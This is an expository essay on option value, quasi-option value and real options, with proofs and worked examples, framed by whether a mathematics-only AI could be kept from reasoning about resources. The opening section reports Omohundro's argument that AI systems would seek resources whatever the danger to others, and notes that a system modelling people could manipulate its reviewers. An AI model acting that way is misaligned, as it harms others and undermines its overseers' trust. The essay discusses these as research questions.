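# Option value and resource acquisition: one idea found in several fields, and whether it can be withheld from a mathematical AI

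## The question, and the mathematics needed to follow it

Option value, in the general sense, is the value of being able to choose later instead of committing now. A town that cuts down a wood cannot get the same wood back, so keeping the choice open has some value even if the town ends up cutting it down anyway. Several fields have some version of this idea. Environmental economists used it to argue for caution about developing wild land. Finance theorists used it to explain why a firm might delay building a factory that already looks profitable. Evolutionary biologists worked out when a bird does better to store food than to eat it. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made a related claim about machines in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that even a chess-playing robot would try to acquire resources, whatever the danger to others, unless its builders took special precautions.

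These conclusions sound alike, and researchers in these fields have asked whether they really are. The environmental economist Anthony Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how the option value in Dixit and Pindyck's book on business investment relates to the one that he, Kenneth Arrow and Claude Henry had described for wild land twenty years earlier.

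The resemblance also serves as a premise in an argument about AI. According to this argument, if people studying forests, factories and birds all reached the same result, it must be easy to reach, and nobody could keep it from a machine able to do serious mathematics, even one that had seen nothing but mathematics. Whether the argument holds depends largely on what "the result" means. The purely mathematical part is very short, as the proofs below show, but it is much less obvious how much that part helps anyone reach a conclusion about forests or robots.

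The argument concerns a domain-restricted system, an AI system that its developers train and use in one field, here mathematics, while deliberately leaving out other knowledge. The general-purpose models that mathematicians use today are not restricted in this way, since they learn from web documents, code and textbooks. *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* (2025) describes a purer case, a hypothetical "AlphaMath" that would start from only the axioms and inference rules of standard set theory, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero started from the rules of its games. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) gave reasons for building systems that know little about people. A system with no model of its human reviewers could not have fitted a design to their approval, so a design that looks good to them is better evidence that it is good. Such a system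 would also be worse at manipulating people, and a bug would be less likely to make it use knowledge of human preferences against them. Kumar and Garrabrant were concerned with knowledge of people, but someone could make a similar case about strategic knowledge. A system that has never learned that resources and open options help with almost any goal might be less likely to pursue them.

Leaving knowledge out of an AI is hard. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever set them. In *Epistemic exclusion*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) asked how one could build a very good mathematician that never knew whether 333 was prime. It would have to avoid multiplying 3 by (100 + 10 + 1), and forget the digit-sum test for divisibility by 3 whenever 333 came up. He observed that most facts are linked to many others, and he knew of nobody at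 the time who had studied how to make such an exclusion last. He also allowed that a practical exclusion might not need to be perfect. It therefore matters how closely reasoning about options is tied to ordinary mathematics.

### The vocabulary of decisions

Most of the relevant theory uses a framework that the statistician L. J. Savage published in 1954. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, gives a compact account of it. A *state of the world* is a way things might be that the agent does not control and is unsure about, such as whether it will rain this afternoon. An outcome is something the agent cares about, such as whether she gets wet on her walk. An act fixes an outcome for every state: "take the umbrella" leads to one outcome if it rains and another if it doesn't. A *decision* is the choice of one act from those available. ("Plan" will do equally well for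 "act".)

To compare acts, the agent needs a number for each outcome and a probability for each state. The *expected value* of an act is the average of its payoffs, with each payoff weighted by the probability of the state that produces it. A bet on a fair coin that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of 5. Payoffs can be amounts of money or utilities, which are numbers that represent how much the agent wants each outcome. With utilities, the same formula covers an agent who dislikes risk.

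An *irreversible action* is one that people cannot undo, or can undo only at a cost, so it removes later choices. Irreversibility comes in degrees. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of primary forest converted to farmland, where a secondary forest may one day grow and look much the same but have a different ecology.

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps to get something else. If the robot's final goal were to win at chess, extra computing hardware would be an instrumental goal, worth having only because it helps the robot win. Savage's framework represents final goals as payoffs but doesn't specify what they are. The proofs below work for any payoffs, which is a large part of why writers on AI find this sort of mathematics interesting.

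### Two lemmas

The monotonicity of the maximum is the simpler of the two facts. The best item in a set is never worse than the best item in any part of that set. In symbols, if S is a part of T, and f is any way of scoring the items, then

max of f over S ≤ max of f over T.

*Proof.* Take the best item in S. It is also in T. So the best item in T scores at least as high. ∎

That is the whole argument, and it involves no probability. (An infinite set may have no single best item, in which case mathematicians use the least upper bound instead of the maximum.) For decisions, it means that an irreversible action, which cuts the set of later plans from T down to S, can never improve the best plan still available, provided the plans' payoffs don't change. The same argument applies to resources. Someone with ten coins can set one aside and do everything that someone with nine can do, so her set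 of possible plans includes all of theirs. But the inequality is weak, because the two maximums are equal if the best plan in T is also in S.

Jensen's inequality for the maximum brings in uncertainty. Choosing after the uncertainty is resolved is, on average, at least as good as choosing before. Write u(a, s) for the payoff of plan a in state s, and E for the average over states. Then

E[max u(a, s)] ≥ max E[u(a, s)],

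where both maxima run over the available plans.

*Proof.* Let a* be the plan with the highest expected value, the one that an agent who must commit now would pick. In each state s, the best plan for that state pays at least as much as a* does, because a* is itself one of the candidates. So max u(a, s) ≥ u(a*, s) in every state. Average both sides over the states. The left side becomes E[max u(a, s)], and the right side becomes the expected value of a*, which is max E[u(a, s)]. ∎

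The step within each state uses the monotonicity of the maximum again, with S containing only the plan a* and T containing all the plans. The only new step is averaging over the states. The proof also shows that the inequality is strict unless one plan is best in every state with positive probability. In that case, learning the state is worth nothing to the agent, because she could follow the same plan whatever she learned.

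The name comes from Jensen's more general theorem about convex functions, those whose graphs sag below any straight line drawn between two of their points. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (1990), in *The Value of Knowledge*, shows the connection with a graph. Suppose there are two states, and the horizontal axis is the probability of the second. The expected value of each plan is then a straight line. An agent who must commit picks the plan whose line is highest at her own probability, so her value follows the upper edge of the lines, which is convex. If she will learn the state before choosing, her expected value is an average of the two end points of that edge, so it lies on the straight line joining them. The vertical gap between this line and the edge is what the knowledge is worth. The economists Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, applied the same inequality to the development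 of wild land and pointed out that their result does not depend on risk aversion, so an agent who is indifferent to risk also gains from waiting to learn.

People seldom learn the state itself. More often they get some evidence and revise their probabilities. The statistician I. J. Good published a theorem for this case in 1967. His proof has the same structure, with the possible results of an experiment in place of the states, and the plan's expected utility given each result in place of the payoff. The agent's present probabilities are the average of the ones she expects to hold after the experiment, so deciding now is worth the maximum of an average, while deciding afterwards is worth the average of the maxima. Skyrms reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched an earlier version in the 1920s in a note he left unpublished, and Torsell finds a forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician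 Janina Hosiasson.

### A worked example

Take two equally likely futures. Plan A pays 10 in the first and 0 in the second. Plan B does the reverse.

| | First future | Second future | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to A now | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Commit to B now | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Learn which future it is, then choose | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Committing now is worth 5 and choosing later is worth 10, so the option to wait adds 5. On Skyrms's kind of graph, the two plans form a V with its lowest point at 5, and the value of learning first is a flat line at 10.

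Now suppose the agent keeps both plans open but learns nothing before she has to choose. She picks one blindly and expects 5, the same as if she had committed earlier. The monotonicity of the maximum guarantees that keeping the options open does no harm, but here it does no good either, so the whole gain of 5 in the earlier case came from learning.

A third plan complicates the relation between the two lemmas, because adding an option can reduce the value of waiting for information. Suppose plan C yields 6 in both futures. An agent who must commit now picks C and gets 6 instead of 5, so the larger set of plans helps her. An agent who learns first still gets 10, because C is never the best plan once the future is known. The value of learning therefore falls from 5 to 4. Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, showed that a change to a decision makes information more valuable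 if and only if it makes the agent's payoff, as a function of her beliefs, more convex. Plan C does the opposite at the bottom of the V, which it flattens.

### What the lemmas leave out

Both lemmas assume that nothing is lost by waiting or storing. In the example, an agent who can learn the future with certainty should pay up to 5 to do so. If her information is only 80 per cent reliable, choosing later is worth 8, and she should pay no more than 3 to wait. Waiting can also cause irreversible losses of the kind she hopes to avoid. The OECD chapter discusses the proposal to delay action on global warming until the science improves. Delay avoids spending that nobody could recover, but it also lets the warming and its damage increase, some of it irreversibly. Neither lemma can rank these losses. What a bird loses by keeping a store of food, or a firm by holding cash, also has to be determined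 outside the mathematics of the maximum.

They also assume that the payoffs do not change while the agent keeps her options open and learns. Skyrms illustrates one way this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. Other agents can change the payoffs in subtler ways. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a psychologist who predicts which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence favouring either, and puts a dollar in that one. Someone then offers you a note saying where the dollar is, and you are 90 per cent confident that the note is right. If you ignore the note, you can expect the full dollar, because the psychologist has put it in the box you would choose. If you read the note, you will follow it and can expect only 90 cents. Here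 free information makes the agent worse off, at least according to causal decision theory, which judges acts by what they cause.

Wheeler reports the usual Bayesian reply, that apparent exceptions like this involve a hidden cost of learning. One could describe the lost ten cents that way, but one finds that cost only by working through what the psychologist did. Nothing in E[max] ≥ max E indicates it. The inequality also fails to show the cost when a rival responds to seeing someone wait or stockpile, which probably happens more often.

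The third omission is how much the agent will learn, and whether she will learn it by waiting. Without learning, the second lemma gives no gain, and the OECD chapter draws the practical conclusion that delay gains nothing if nothing can resolve the ignorance. Fisher and Hanemann compare a case where the uncertainty is resolved by the second period with one where it is not, and they assume that what people learn does not depend on how much land they develop in the first period. That seems fair for their example, where research on a wild plant reveals its value and ploughing up its habitat would not. In other cases the information comes only from going ahead. A company that wants to know whether there is oil under a field may have to drill. If it holds back, it keeps the option open but learns nothing about what the option is worth.

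## Option value in environmental economics

The economist Burton Weisbrod introduced option value in 1964 with the example of a park. Suppose one person owns a grove of giant sequoias and charges each visitor the most that visitor would pay. If the revenue doesn't cover the costs, the owner should close the park by the usual test of efficiency. Weisbrod objected that this test leaves out people who aren't visiting this year but might want to later. Many of them would pay something now to keep that option, including some who will never come. The owner cannot easily charge them, because they have the option as long as the park is open, whether or not they pay. A park can therefore lose money and still be worth more than it costs, which Weisbrod took as a possible case for a public subsidy.

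He thought that some demand of this kind exists for every good but usually hardly matters. Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, set out his conditions for it to be significant: people buy the good rarely and are unsure whether they will want it, they cannot buy it now and store it, and restarting production after a stop is very expensive. A visit to a sequoia grove meets these conditions, while bread more or less fails all of them. Reiling and Anderson add that the good must have no close substitute. They also argue that if a valley has option value, the output of a dam that would flood it could have option value too, provided the output were unique enough. This is awkward for anyone who wants to use option value only in defence of nature.

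### The dispute over its sign

Economists already used consumer's surplus, the difference between the most someone would pay for a good and its price, to measure what people gain from it. If a person is unsure whether she will want the good, an analyst can average her surplus over the possible futures. Millard Long, replying to Weisbrod in 1967, thought option value was just this average, and called it "the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus". Cotton Lindsay answered that people would pay something extra for certainty, as they do when they buy insurance.

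Later writers made the question precise by defining the *option price*, the most a person would pay now, whatever happens later, for guaranteed access. Option value in this narrow sense is the option price minus the expected consumer's surplus. Economists disagreed about whether that difference is always positive.

An example shows why it might not be. A hiker with 100 dollars has an even chance of wanting to visit the park next year. If she does, the visit will be worth 64 dollars to her, so her expected surplus is 32 dollars. She dislikes risk, and her utility is the square root of her money.

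Suppose first that wanting to go and finding the park closed would be as bad for her as losing 64 dollars. Without guaranteed access, her utility is equally likely to be 6 (the square root of 36) or 10 (the square root of 100). The average is 8, the same as having 64 dollars for certain. She will therefore pay up to 36 dollars for access, and her option value is 4 dollars.

Now suppose that she would be just as content without the park, and that a visit would be as good as finding 64 dollars. Buying access is now a gamble, because she pays for certain but gains only half the time. The most she will pay is about 29.40 dollars, and her option value is about minus 2.60 dollars. Her dislike of risk and her expected surplus are the same in both cases.

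The early papers differed in much the same way. Byerlee (1971) assigned no loss to a person who wants the good and cannot have it, and concluded that a risk-averse person would pay less than the expected surplus. Cicchetti and Freeman (1971), in *Option Demand and Consumer Surplus*, objected that this loss had to be counted, and concluded that option value is never negative for risk-averse people. A year later Richard Schmalensee showed that it could be positive or negative.

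Robert Anderson (1980), in *A Note on Option Value and the Expected Value of Consumer's Surplus*, traced the conflict to two assumptions that Cicchetti and Freeman had made and Schmalensee had not. They assumed explicitly that a person with access to the good and a given income is equally well off whether or not she turns out to want it, and implicitly that her income is the same in every future. Together, these assumptions make the option a complete insurance policy, because its holder ends up equally well off whatever happens.

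His derivation is short. Write Uᵢ for her utility in future i when she has access, Yᵢ for her income, Sᵢ for her surplus and OP for the option price. By definition, paying OP in every future leaves her with the same expected utility as paying Sᵢ in each future i, since either payment exactly uses up what access is worth to her:

E[Uᵢ(Yᵢ − OP)] = E[Uᵢ(Yᵢ − Sᵢ)].

The utility curve of a risk-averse person bends downward, so it lies below any line that touches it. If mᵢ is the slope of the curve at Yᵢ − OP, which is what one more dollar would be worth to her there, then

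Uᵢ(Yᵢ − Sᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(Yᵢ − OP) + mᵢ(OP − Sᵢ).

Averaging over the futures and cancelling the equal terms leaves E[mᵢ(OP − Sᵢ)] ≥ 0. If mᵢ is the same in every future, it drops out, and OP is at least as large as the expected surplus, which is Cicchetti and Freeman's result. If a dollar is worth less to her in the futures where her surplus is large, as in the windfall case, this no longer follows, and OP can be smaller than the expected surplus. Anderson judged the result correct given its assumptions but of little practical use, because very few real investments guarantee people the same utility whatever happens.

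In 1982 Richard Bishop considered the case where supply is uncertain instead of demand. The hiker knows that she will want to visit the park but not whether it will still be there. A project that guarantees the park removes a risk and adds none, and Bishop found that its option value is positive. This result depends on the project making supply certain. As Graham-Tomasi and Myers report in *On Supply Side Option Value* (1989), Freeman pointed out that a project may instead replace a certain but poor situation with an uncertain improvement, and he claimed that the sign of option value is then indeterminate. Graham-Tomasi and Myers found that the sign can still be determined by asking what sure payment would leave the hiker as well off without the project as with it. By that measure, the option value of an uncertain improvement is never positive, since she would give up something to avoid the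 gamble. They described their results as basically negative. Without strong restrictions on people's preferences or on the projects, one can infer little about the option price from expected surplus.

Some economists doubted that governments should count this kind of option value. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that when a public project spreads its risks over a large population, each person's share is so small that the state can act as if it were indifferent to risk. The insurance premium then disappears, and so does option value. Schmalensee replied that the benefits of public projects usually go to a fraction of society, so each person's share of the risk is often larger. He still advised analysts to use expected surplus, because he saw no better practical method.

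### A value that does not need risk aversion

By then Arrow had helped to develop a different argument for caution. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry, in papers of the same year, considered a decision-maker who cares only about average outcomes. She still has a reason to hold back from developing a piece of land if development is irreversible and she will learn more about the land's value before her next decision. Arrow and Fisher wrote, as quoted by Basili and Fontini (2005) in *Quasi-option value under ambiguity*, that the restriction on reversing a decision produces "something of the feel of risk aversion". They called the extra value of holding back *quasi-option value* to distinguish it from Weisbrod's option value. Henry called the resulting tendency to hold back the irreversibility effect,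 a name that Reiling and Anderson thought would have caused less confusion.

They criticised a common shortcut in cost-benefit analysis. An analyst who doesn't know what a forest will be worth in thirty years uses the average of the possible values as if it were known to be the true value. As Basili and Fontini summarise Henry's result, this can lead to the wrong decision even when the decision-maker is neutral towards risk. The calculation leaves out her ability to act on the true value later, provided the forest is still there.

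The standard model has two periods. In the first, the decision-maker either develops the land or preserves it. If she develops, it stays developed. If she preserves, she chooses again in the second period. Let b be the benefit of preserving in the first period, and let P and D be the second-period payoffs from preserving and from developing at that point, either of which may be uncertain now. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines two values for preserving in the first period, which in this notation are

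with learning: b + E[max(P, D)]

without learning: b + max(E[P], E[D]).

Quasi-option value is the first minus the second. The term b cancels, leaving the gap in Jensen's inequality for the maximum, so quasi-option value is never negative. Developing at once has the same value with or without learning because it leaves nothing to choose in the second period, so the new information can help her only if she has preserved the land.

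Suppose the owner of a wood would get 10 now and 60 later by developing it at once. If she preserves it, she gets nothing now, but later it will be worth either 100 or 0 as a wood, with equal probability, and she can still develop it then for 60.

| First-period choice | Now | Later, if the wood is valuable | Later, if it is worthless | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop | 10 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
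| Preserve, choose again without learning | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Preserve, learn, then choose | 0 | 100 | 60 | 80 |

In the second row she develops later, because 60 is better than the wood's average value of 50. In the third row she keeps the wood if it proves valuable and develops it if not, so her expected value is 80, the average of 100 and 60. The quasi-option value is 80 minus 60, or 20. An owner who ignores the chance to learn develops now because 70 is more than 60, while one who takes it into account waits because 80 is more than 70.

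Arrow and Fisher thought of quasi-option value as a tax that would correct the first owner's mistake. If she had to pay 20 to develop early, she would compare 50 from developing now with 60 from waiting, and she would preserve the wood even if she knew nothing about the theory. But the tax is right only if her original calculation allows for developing later. Many analysts compare developing now with preserving forever, which here means comparing 70 with 50. The net present value of developing is then 20, so a quasi-option value of 20 only produces a tie. Traeger shows that one must also add the value of being able to develop later even without learning, which is 10 here (60 minus 50). Together, the two values add 30 to the case for waiting.

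Definitions of quasi-option value also vary. The OECD chapter measures it as the value of waiting minus the value of the best immediate commitment, which makes it 10 instead of 20 in this example. This is closer to option value in finance theory. Both definitions lead to the same decision, but anyone comparing published figures should check which definition each one uses.

### What a positive quasi-option value implies

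Quasi-option value doesn't imply that the land should stay wild. In 1984 A. Myrick Freeman, who co-wrote the 1971 paper, argued that quasi-option value need not be positive. Fisher and Hanemann replied in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (1985) that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. If the wood would yield 25 now instead of 10, developing at once would be worth 85 and waiting only 80, so the owner should develop, even though the quasi-option value would still be 20. Arrow and Fisher had already said that irreversibility lowers the net benefit of developing, and that one then weighs benefits against costs as usual.

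Fisher and Hanemann did agree with Freeman that nobody can estimate quasi-option value separately and then add it to the analysis. An analyst finds it by comparing a sound analysis with one that ignores learning, and after doing the sound one, the analyst already knows what to decide. Quasi-option value therefore differs in kind from Weisbrod's option value, which people would pay for. The OECD chapter warns against adding quasi-option value to a list of a forest's benefits, alongside timber and recreation.

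Quasi-option value can also be zero, because learning has no value when the same choice is best whatever the news. The owner of a wood that would later be worth either 100 or 70 would keep it in both cases. Theodore Graham-Tomasi (1993), in a survey also called *Quasi-Option Value*, found the same in a model with many periods. The prospect of better information matters only if some possible news would lead the owner to develop further and some would make her wish she had more land left.

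Few estimates of the size of option value exist, and they disagree. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), in which uncertainty about the forest's value justified more conservation, but much less than ordinary questions of valuation did, such as how to count the benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) asked people what they would pay to improve water quality in Clear Lake, Iowa, either at once or after a year in which they could learn more. The implied cost of committing early was more than 75 per cent of the average sum people would pay. The sample was only 158 people, and answers about hypothetical payments are weaker evidence than actual payments, so the Iowa figure probably shouldn't carry much weight for forests.

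### When only development brings the information

Freeman had a second objection, which Miller and Lad made independently. The owner may have to develop to learn, like the company that has to drill for oil. Fisher and Hanemann accepted that their conclusions do not apply to this case, which they call dependent learning. If the owner of the wood could learn only by developing, preserving all of it would be worth only 60, and the argument for waiting would no longer hold.

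How much this matters depends on how much development it takes to learn. Freeman assumed that even the smallest development reveals everything. Suppose that is true of the wood, and that all the payoffs scale with its area. If the owner clears a tenth of it, she can expect 7 from that part (a tenth of 70) and 72 from the rest (nine tenths of 80). The total is 79, compared with 70 from clearing everything and 60 from clearing nothing. A trial on half the wood would give 75. So dependent learning can favour some development and still count heavily against developing the whole, though a trial would be worth less if clearing part of the wood removed more than a proportional share of its wildlife.

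Fisher and Hanemann concluded that the relation between the amount of development and the amount learned has to be determined from the facts of each case. They expected that in environmental disputes, where the main uncertainty is usually about what the wild land is worth, people could more often learn without developing it. Graham-Tomasi adds that conservation may increase what people learn, which would strengthen the case for delaying development.

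### Epstein's condition

In the wood example the owner develops either everything or nothing, and better information can only favour preserving. Many decisions are instead about how much to use and how much to leave. For such decisions, Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that someone who expects to learn more should not always leave more.

Suppose a village has two trees and can sell each of them this year for 40. Next year will bring either a flood or a hard winter, with equal chance, and either would do 100 of damage. The timber of one tree can prevent the damage if the villagers have already made it into a barrier for the flood or firewood for the winter. If they won't learn in time which is coming, they should keep both trees and prepare for each. That prevents 100 of damage and costs 80 in lost sales, a gain of 20, while keeping one tree prevents 50 on average and costs 40, a gain of 10. If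 they will learn in time, they need only one tree and should sell the other, so in this case the prospect of learning leads them to cut more.

At a price of 60, expecting to learn has the opposite effect. Without learning, they should sell both trees, because keeping one would lose them 10 on average and keeping both 20. If they expect to learn, they should keep one, for a gain of 40.

Epstein's condition, as Graham-Tomasi restates it for natural resources, concerns the value of leaving one more unit of the stock. This marginal value depends on the probabilities that the decision-maker will assign to the possible futures when she next chooses. Better information spreads those later probabilities further apart without changing their average. She should leave more if the marginal value is a convex function of the probabilities, because the spread then raises its average, and less if it is concave,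 because the spread then lowers it. The total value of the stock is always convex in the probabilities, but that is not enough to show that she should leave more.

The two trees differ in this respect. The first is worth 50 to villagers who think flood and cold equally likely and 100 to villagers who know which is coming, so its marginal value is convex. The second is also worth 50 at even odds, because it protects against the other danger, but it is worth nothing once they know, so its marginal value is concave. At a price of 60, learning which danger is coming changes what they should do with the first tree, and at 40 it changes what they should do with the second.

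Graham-Tomasi showed that the condition holds in a fairly broad class of resource problems, both for stocks that only run down and for those that regrow. In his model the later decision is only how much more to extract, at a fixed profit per unit. With two periods, the condition holds because the owner can later either sell a unit she left standing or keep it, so the unit is worth whichever is greater. The greater of two straight-line functions of the probabilities is convex, like the upper edge of the lines on Skyrms's graph. The villagers fall outside this class because they also have to decide what to make of the timber, and knowing what to make saves them a tree.

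## Real options in finance

Finance theorists arrived at the value of waiting by studying how to price contracts. A *call option* on a share gives its holder the right to buy the share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. Suppose a share will be worth either 130 or 70 next year, and you have an option to buy it then for 100. If the share rises, you buy it and gain 30. If it falls, you let the option lapse and lose only what you paid for it. If the two possible prices were 160 and 40, the share would have the same average value, but the option would pay 60 or nothing. More uncertainty makes the option more valuable, because the holder gains from the rises and can ignore the falls.

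Stewart Myers applied this idea to companies in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1976), while trying to explain why the tax advantages of debt do not lead them to borrow as much as possible. In the published version (1977), he pointed out that many corporate assets, especially growth opportunities, resemble call options. For example, a firm with a patent can pay for a factory and receive the profits, or decide not to build if the market turns out badly. Myers called these opportunities *real options*. The term now covers any right, without the obligation, to make, delay, expand or abandon an investment in a physical or business asset.

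Debt can make a firm waste such options. Suppose a firm owes 50 and has nothing except the chance to spend 100 on a project worth 120. If the shareholders put up the 100, the creditors take the first 50 of the proceeds and the shareholders get only 70, so they will turn the project down even though it would create 20 of value. Lenders who foresee this will offer less for the firm's debt, so a firm whose value lies mostly in future choices has a reason to borrow less.

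In 1985, Michael Brennan and Eduardo Schwartz modelled a mine to study when to use a real option. As Davis and Cairns (2015) describe the model in *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, the firm can open, close and reopen the mine as often as it likes but pays a cost each time it switches, while the price of its output moves at random. The firm should open an idle mine when the price rises to a certain level and close a working one when the price falls to a second, lower level. Between those levels, it should leave the mine as it is. One of two identical mines facing the same price may therefore be open and the other closed, though neither owner has made a mistake. Economists call this dependence on the past *hysteresis*.

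### The factory example

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) introduces the timing problem with the example of a widget factory. Siddiqui works through the figures in *TIØ 1*, his lecture notes on energy finance. They are exactly double those in Pindyck's earlier version of the example, in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990).

The factory costs 1,600, which the firm cannot recover. It takes no time to build and produces one widget a year for ever at no running cost. A widget sells for 200 now. Next year the price will move to 300 or 100, with equal probability, and stay there. Interest is 10 per cent, so an income of 1 a year for ever, starting next year, is worth 10 today. The example assumes that investors can diversify the risk away, so the firm can discount at the ordinary interest rate.

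The *net present value* of an investment is the value today of everything it will bring in, minus the value today of what it costs. Business schools usually teach students to invest if this number is positive. The table gives both plans in today's money.

| | Price rises to 300 | Price falls to 100 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 200 + 3,000 − 1,600 = 1,600 | 200 + 1,000 − 1,600 = −400 | 600 |
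| Wait, and build only if the price rises | 3,000 − 1,455 = 1,545 | 0 | 773 |

(The 1,455 is the present value of 1,600 paid a year later.) Building now has a positive net present value, so the usual rule is to build, but waiting is worth 173 more. Fisher interprets this difference as the value of the option to postpone. One can also count the loss of the option as a cost. A firm that builds today spends 1,600 and gives up an opportunity worth 773, for a total of 2,373, which is more than the factory's value of 2,200.

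Under the usual rule, the firm would build the factory at any cost up to 2,200. But it should build at once only if the cost is below about 1,283. Between 1,283 and 3,300, it should wait and build if the price rises. A firm that followed the usual rule would therefore build too early at costs between 1,283 and 2,200, and between 2,200 and 3,300 it would give up an opportunity that still has some value.

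This decision depends on how far the price could fall, not on how far it could rise. Siddiqui calls this the bad news principle and traces it to a 1983 paper by Ben Bernanke. If the price rises, the firm will sell widgets from next year whether it builds now or waits, so a larger rise would add the same amount to the value of both plans. If the price falls, the firm loses only if it has already built. When the price could move 50 per cent up or down, the firm should build at once if a widget sells for more than 249 today. With moves of 75 per cent, the threshold rises to 388, entirely because of the deeper possible fall.

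As with quasi-option value, the result does not depend on risk aversion. A firm that builds now can sell 11 widgets forward at 200 each, for delivery next year. The gain or loss on that contract offsets the change in the factory's value, so the firm bears no price risk. With this hedge, investing now is still worth 600, and waiting is still better.

Option theorists have a second way to arrive at 773. Suppose the firm keeps the opportunity to build and sells 8.5 widgets short, which means that it borrows them, sells them now and has to buy them back next year. If the price rises, the opportunity will be worth 1,700 and the widgets will cost 2,550. If it falls, the opportunity will be worthless and the widgets will cost 850. The combination is worth minus 850 either way, so it carries no risk and must earn the interest rate of 10 per cent. The lender of the widgets will also want a fee of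 170, since he could have earned 10 per cent by selling them and has no reason to expect their price to rise. These conditions hold only if the opportunity is worth 773 today. With this method, nobody needs to decide how much extra return the risk deserves, but it requires a traded asset that moves exactly with the price of widgets, and an entirely new product may not have one.

Other kinds of uncertainty can justify waiting. If the price of widgets were fixed at 200 but the cost of the factory were about to change from 1,600 to either 800 or 2,400, waiting would be worth 636, compared with 600 for building now. But if the firm can find out the cost only by starting work, it may do better to start, like the oil company that has to drill.

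Real options can also concern the size of an investment. In another of Siddiqui's examples, a power company needs 100 megawatts of new capacity this year and 100 more next year. Building a coal plant big enough for both and running it for ever would have a present value cost of 579 million dollars, compared with 611 million for two small oil plants at the present price of oil. But next year the yearly cost of running an oil plant will change from 20 million to either 10 or 30 million. If the company builds one oil plant now and chooses the second plant after seeing the new price, its expected cost falls to 555 million. A small plant can therefore be worth building even when a large one is cheaper per megawatt.

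### When to stop waiting

The price of widgets changes only once, so the firm has no reason to wait more than a year. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, solved a case in which the project's value keeps changing. A firm can pay a fixed cost I at any time and receive a project worth V. It knows V today, but V then changes by random percentages. The *volatility*, σ, is roughly the standard deviation of these changes over a year. Because the option never expires, the firm's problem depends on V but not on the date, and the best plan is to invest the first time V reaches some threshold C.

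A higher threshold gives a larger profit, C − I, but the firm has to wait longer for it. In their working version (1982) McDonald and Siegel used a known result from probability theory to compare the two. If the project is worth V now, a dollar that will arrive when its value first reaches C is worth (V/C)^β today. The number β, which is greater than 1, measures how heavily the delay counts. If β is 2, a dollar that arrives when the project has doubled in value is worth 25 cents now. The option is therefore worth

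(C − I) × (V/C)^β,

and the firm should choose the C that makes this as large as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to C equal to zero gives C = β(C − I), so the firm should invest when the project's value reaches

V* = β/(β − 1) × I.

To find β, one needs the interest rate r and the *payout rate* δ. The payout rate is the income that the owner of a finished project receives each year, as a share of the project's value. A firm that is still waiting goes without this income. β is then the positive solution of

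½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0.

For a risk-neutral investor, the first two terms add up to the average growth rate of V^β. The option pays no income while the firm holds it, so the equation requires the option's value to grow on average at the interest rate.

With an interest rate and a payout rate of 4 per cent each and a volatility of 20 per cent, the middle term disappears, leaving 0.02 × β(β − 1) = 0.04. Then β(β − 1) = 2, so β = 2 and the threshold is 2/(2 − 1) = 2 times the cost. The firm should wait even when the project is worth 1.9 times its cost. When the project is worth exactly its cost, its net present value is zero, but the option to invest is worth a quarter of the cost.

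These are not extreme assumptions. Pindyck considered volatilities of 20 to 30 per cent conservative for many projects. The formula gives these thresholds for other values:

| Interest rate | Payout rate | Volatility | β | Threshold, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 10% | 3.37 | 1.42 |
| 4% | 4% | 20% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4% | 4% | 30% | 1.57 | 2.76 |
| 4% | 8% | 20% | 3.56 | 1.39 |
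| 8% | 4% | 20% | 1.56 | 2.78 |
| 8% | 8% | 20% | 2.56 | 1.64 |

The last two rows explain why Pindyck wrote that a higher interest rate raises the threshold, while McDonald and Siegel found that it lowers it. Pindyck kept the payout rate fixed, so when the interest rate rises, the project's value grows faster and delaying the investment reduces its cost in today's money. McDonald and Siegel kept the project's growth rate fixed, so the payout rate rises with the interest rate and waiting means giving up more income. Both results are correct under their own assumptions, and a firm would have to know which assumption fits its project.

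The rule also applies to only one project at a time. In 1993 Dixit argued that a firm choosing between a small project and a large one could value each separately, wait for the threshold of the better one, and above it take whichever project had the higher net present value. Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve (2003), in *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects*, showed that this is wrong whenever the small project is sometimes worth choosing. Suppose a firm can build either a gas plant or a larger nuclear one. At moderate electricity prices it should build the gas plant, and at high prices the nuclear one. Near the price where the two are equally good, it should wait, because a modest change in price would make one clearly better. If the price then falls far enough, the firm should stop waiting and build the gas plant. So a fall in price can trigger investment, which never happens with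 a single threshold.

### What makes waiting less valuable

Lost income is the simplest cost of waiting. Doubling the payout rate in the table from 4 to 8 per cent reduces the threshold from 2 to 1.39. As the payout rate grows without limit, the threshold falls towards the cost of investing and the usual rule becomes correct. If the payout rate were zero, the firm would lose nothing by waiting and would never invest, however valuable the project became. The usual rule is also correct when the firm must invest now or never, which is nearly the case when a patent or mineral lease is about to expire.

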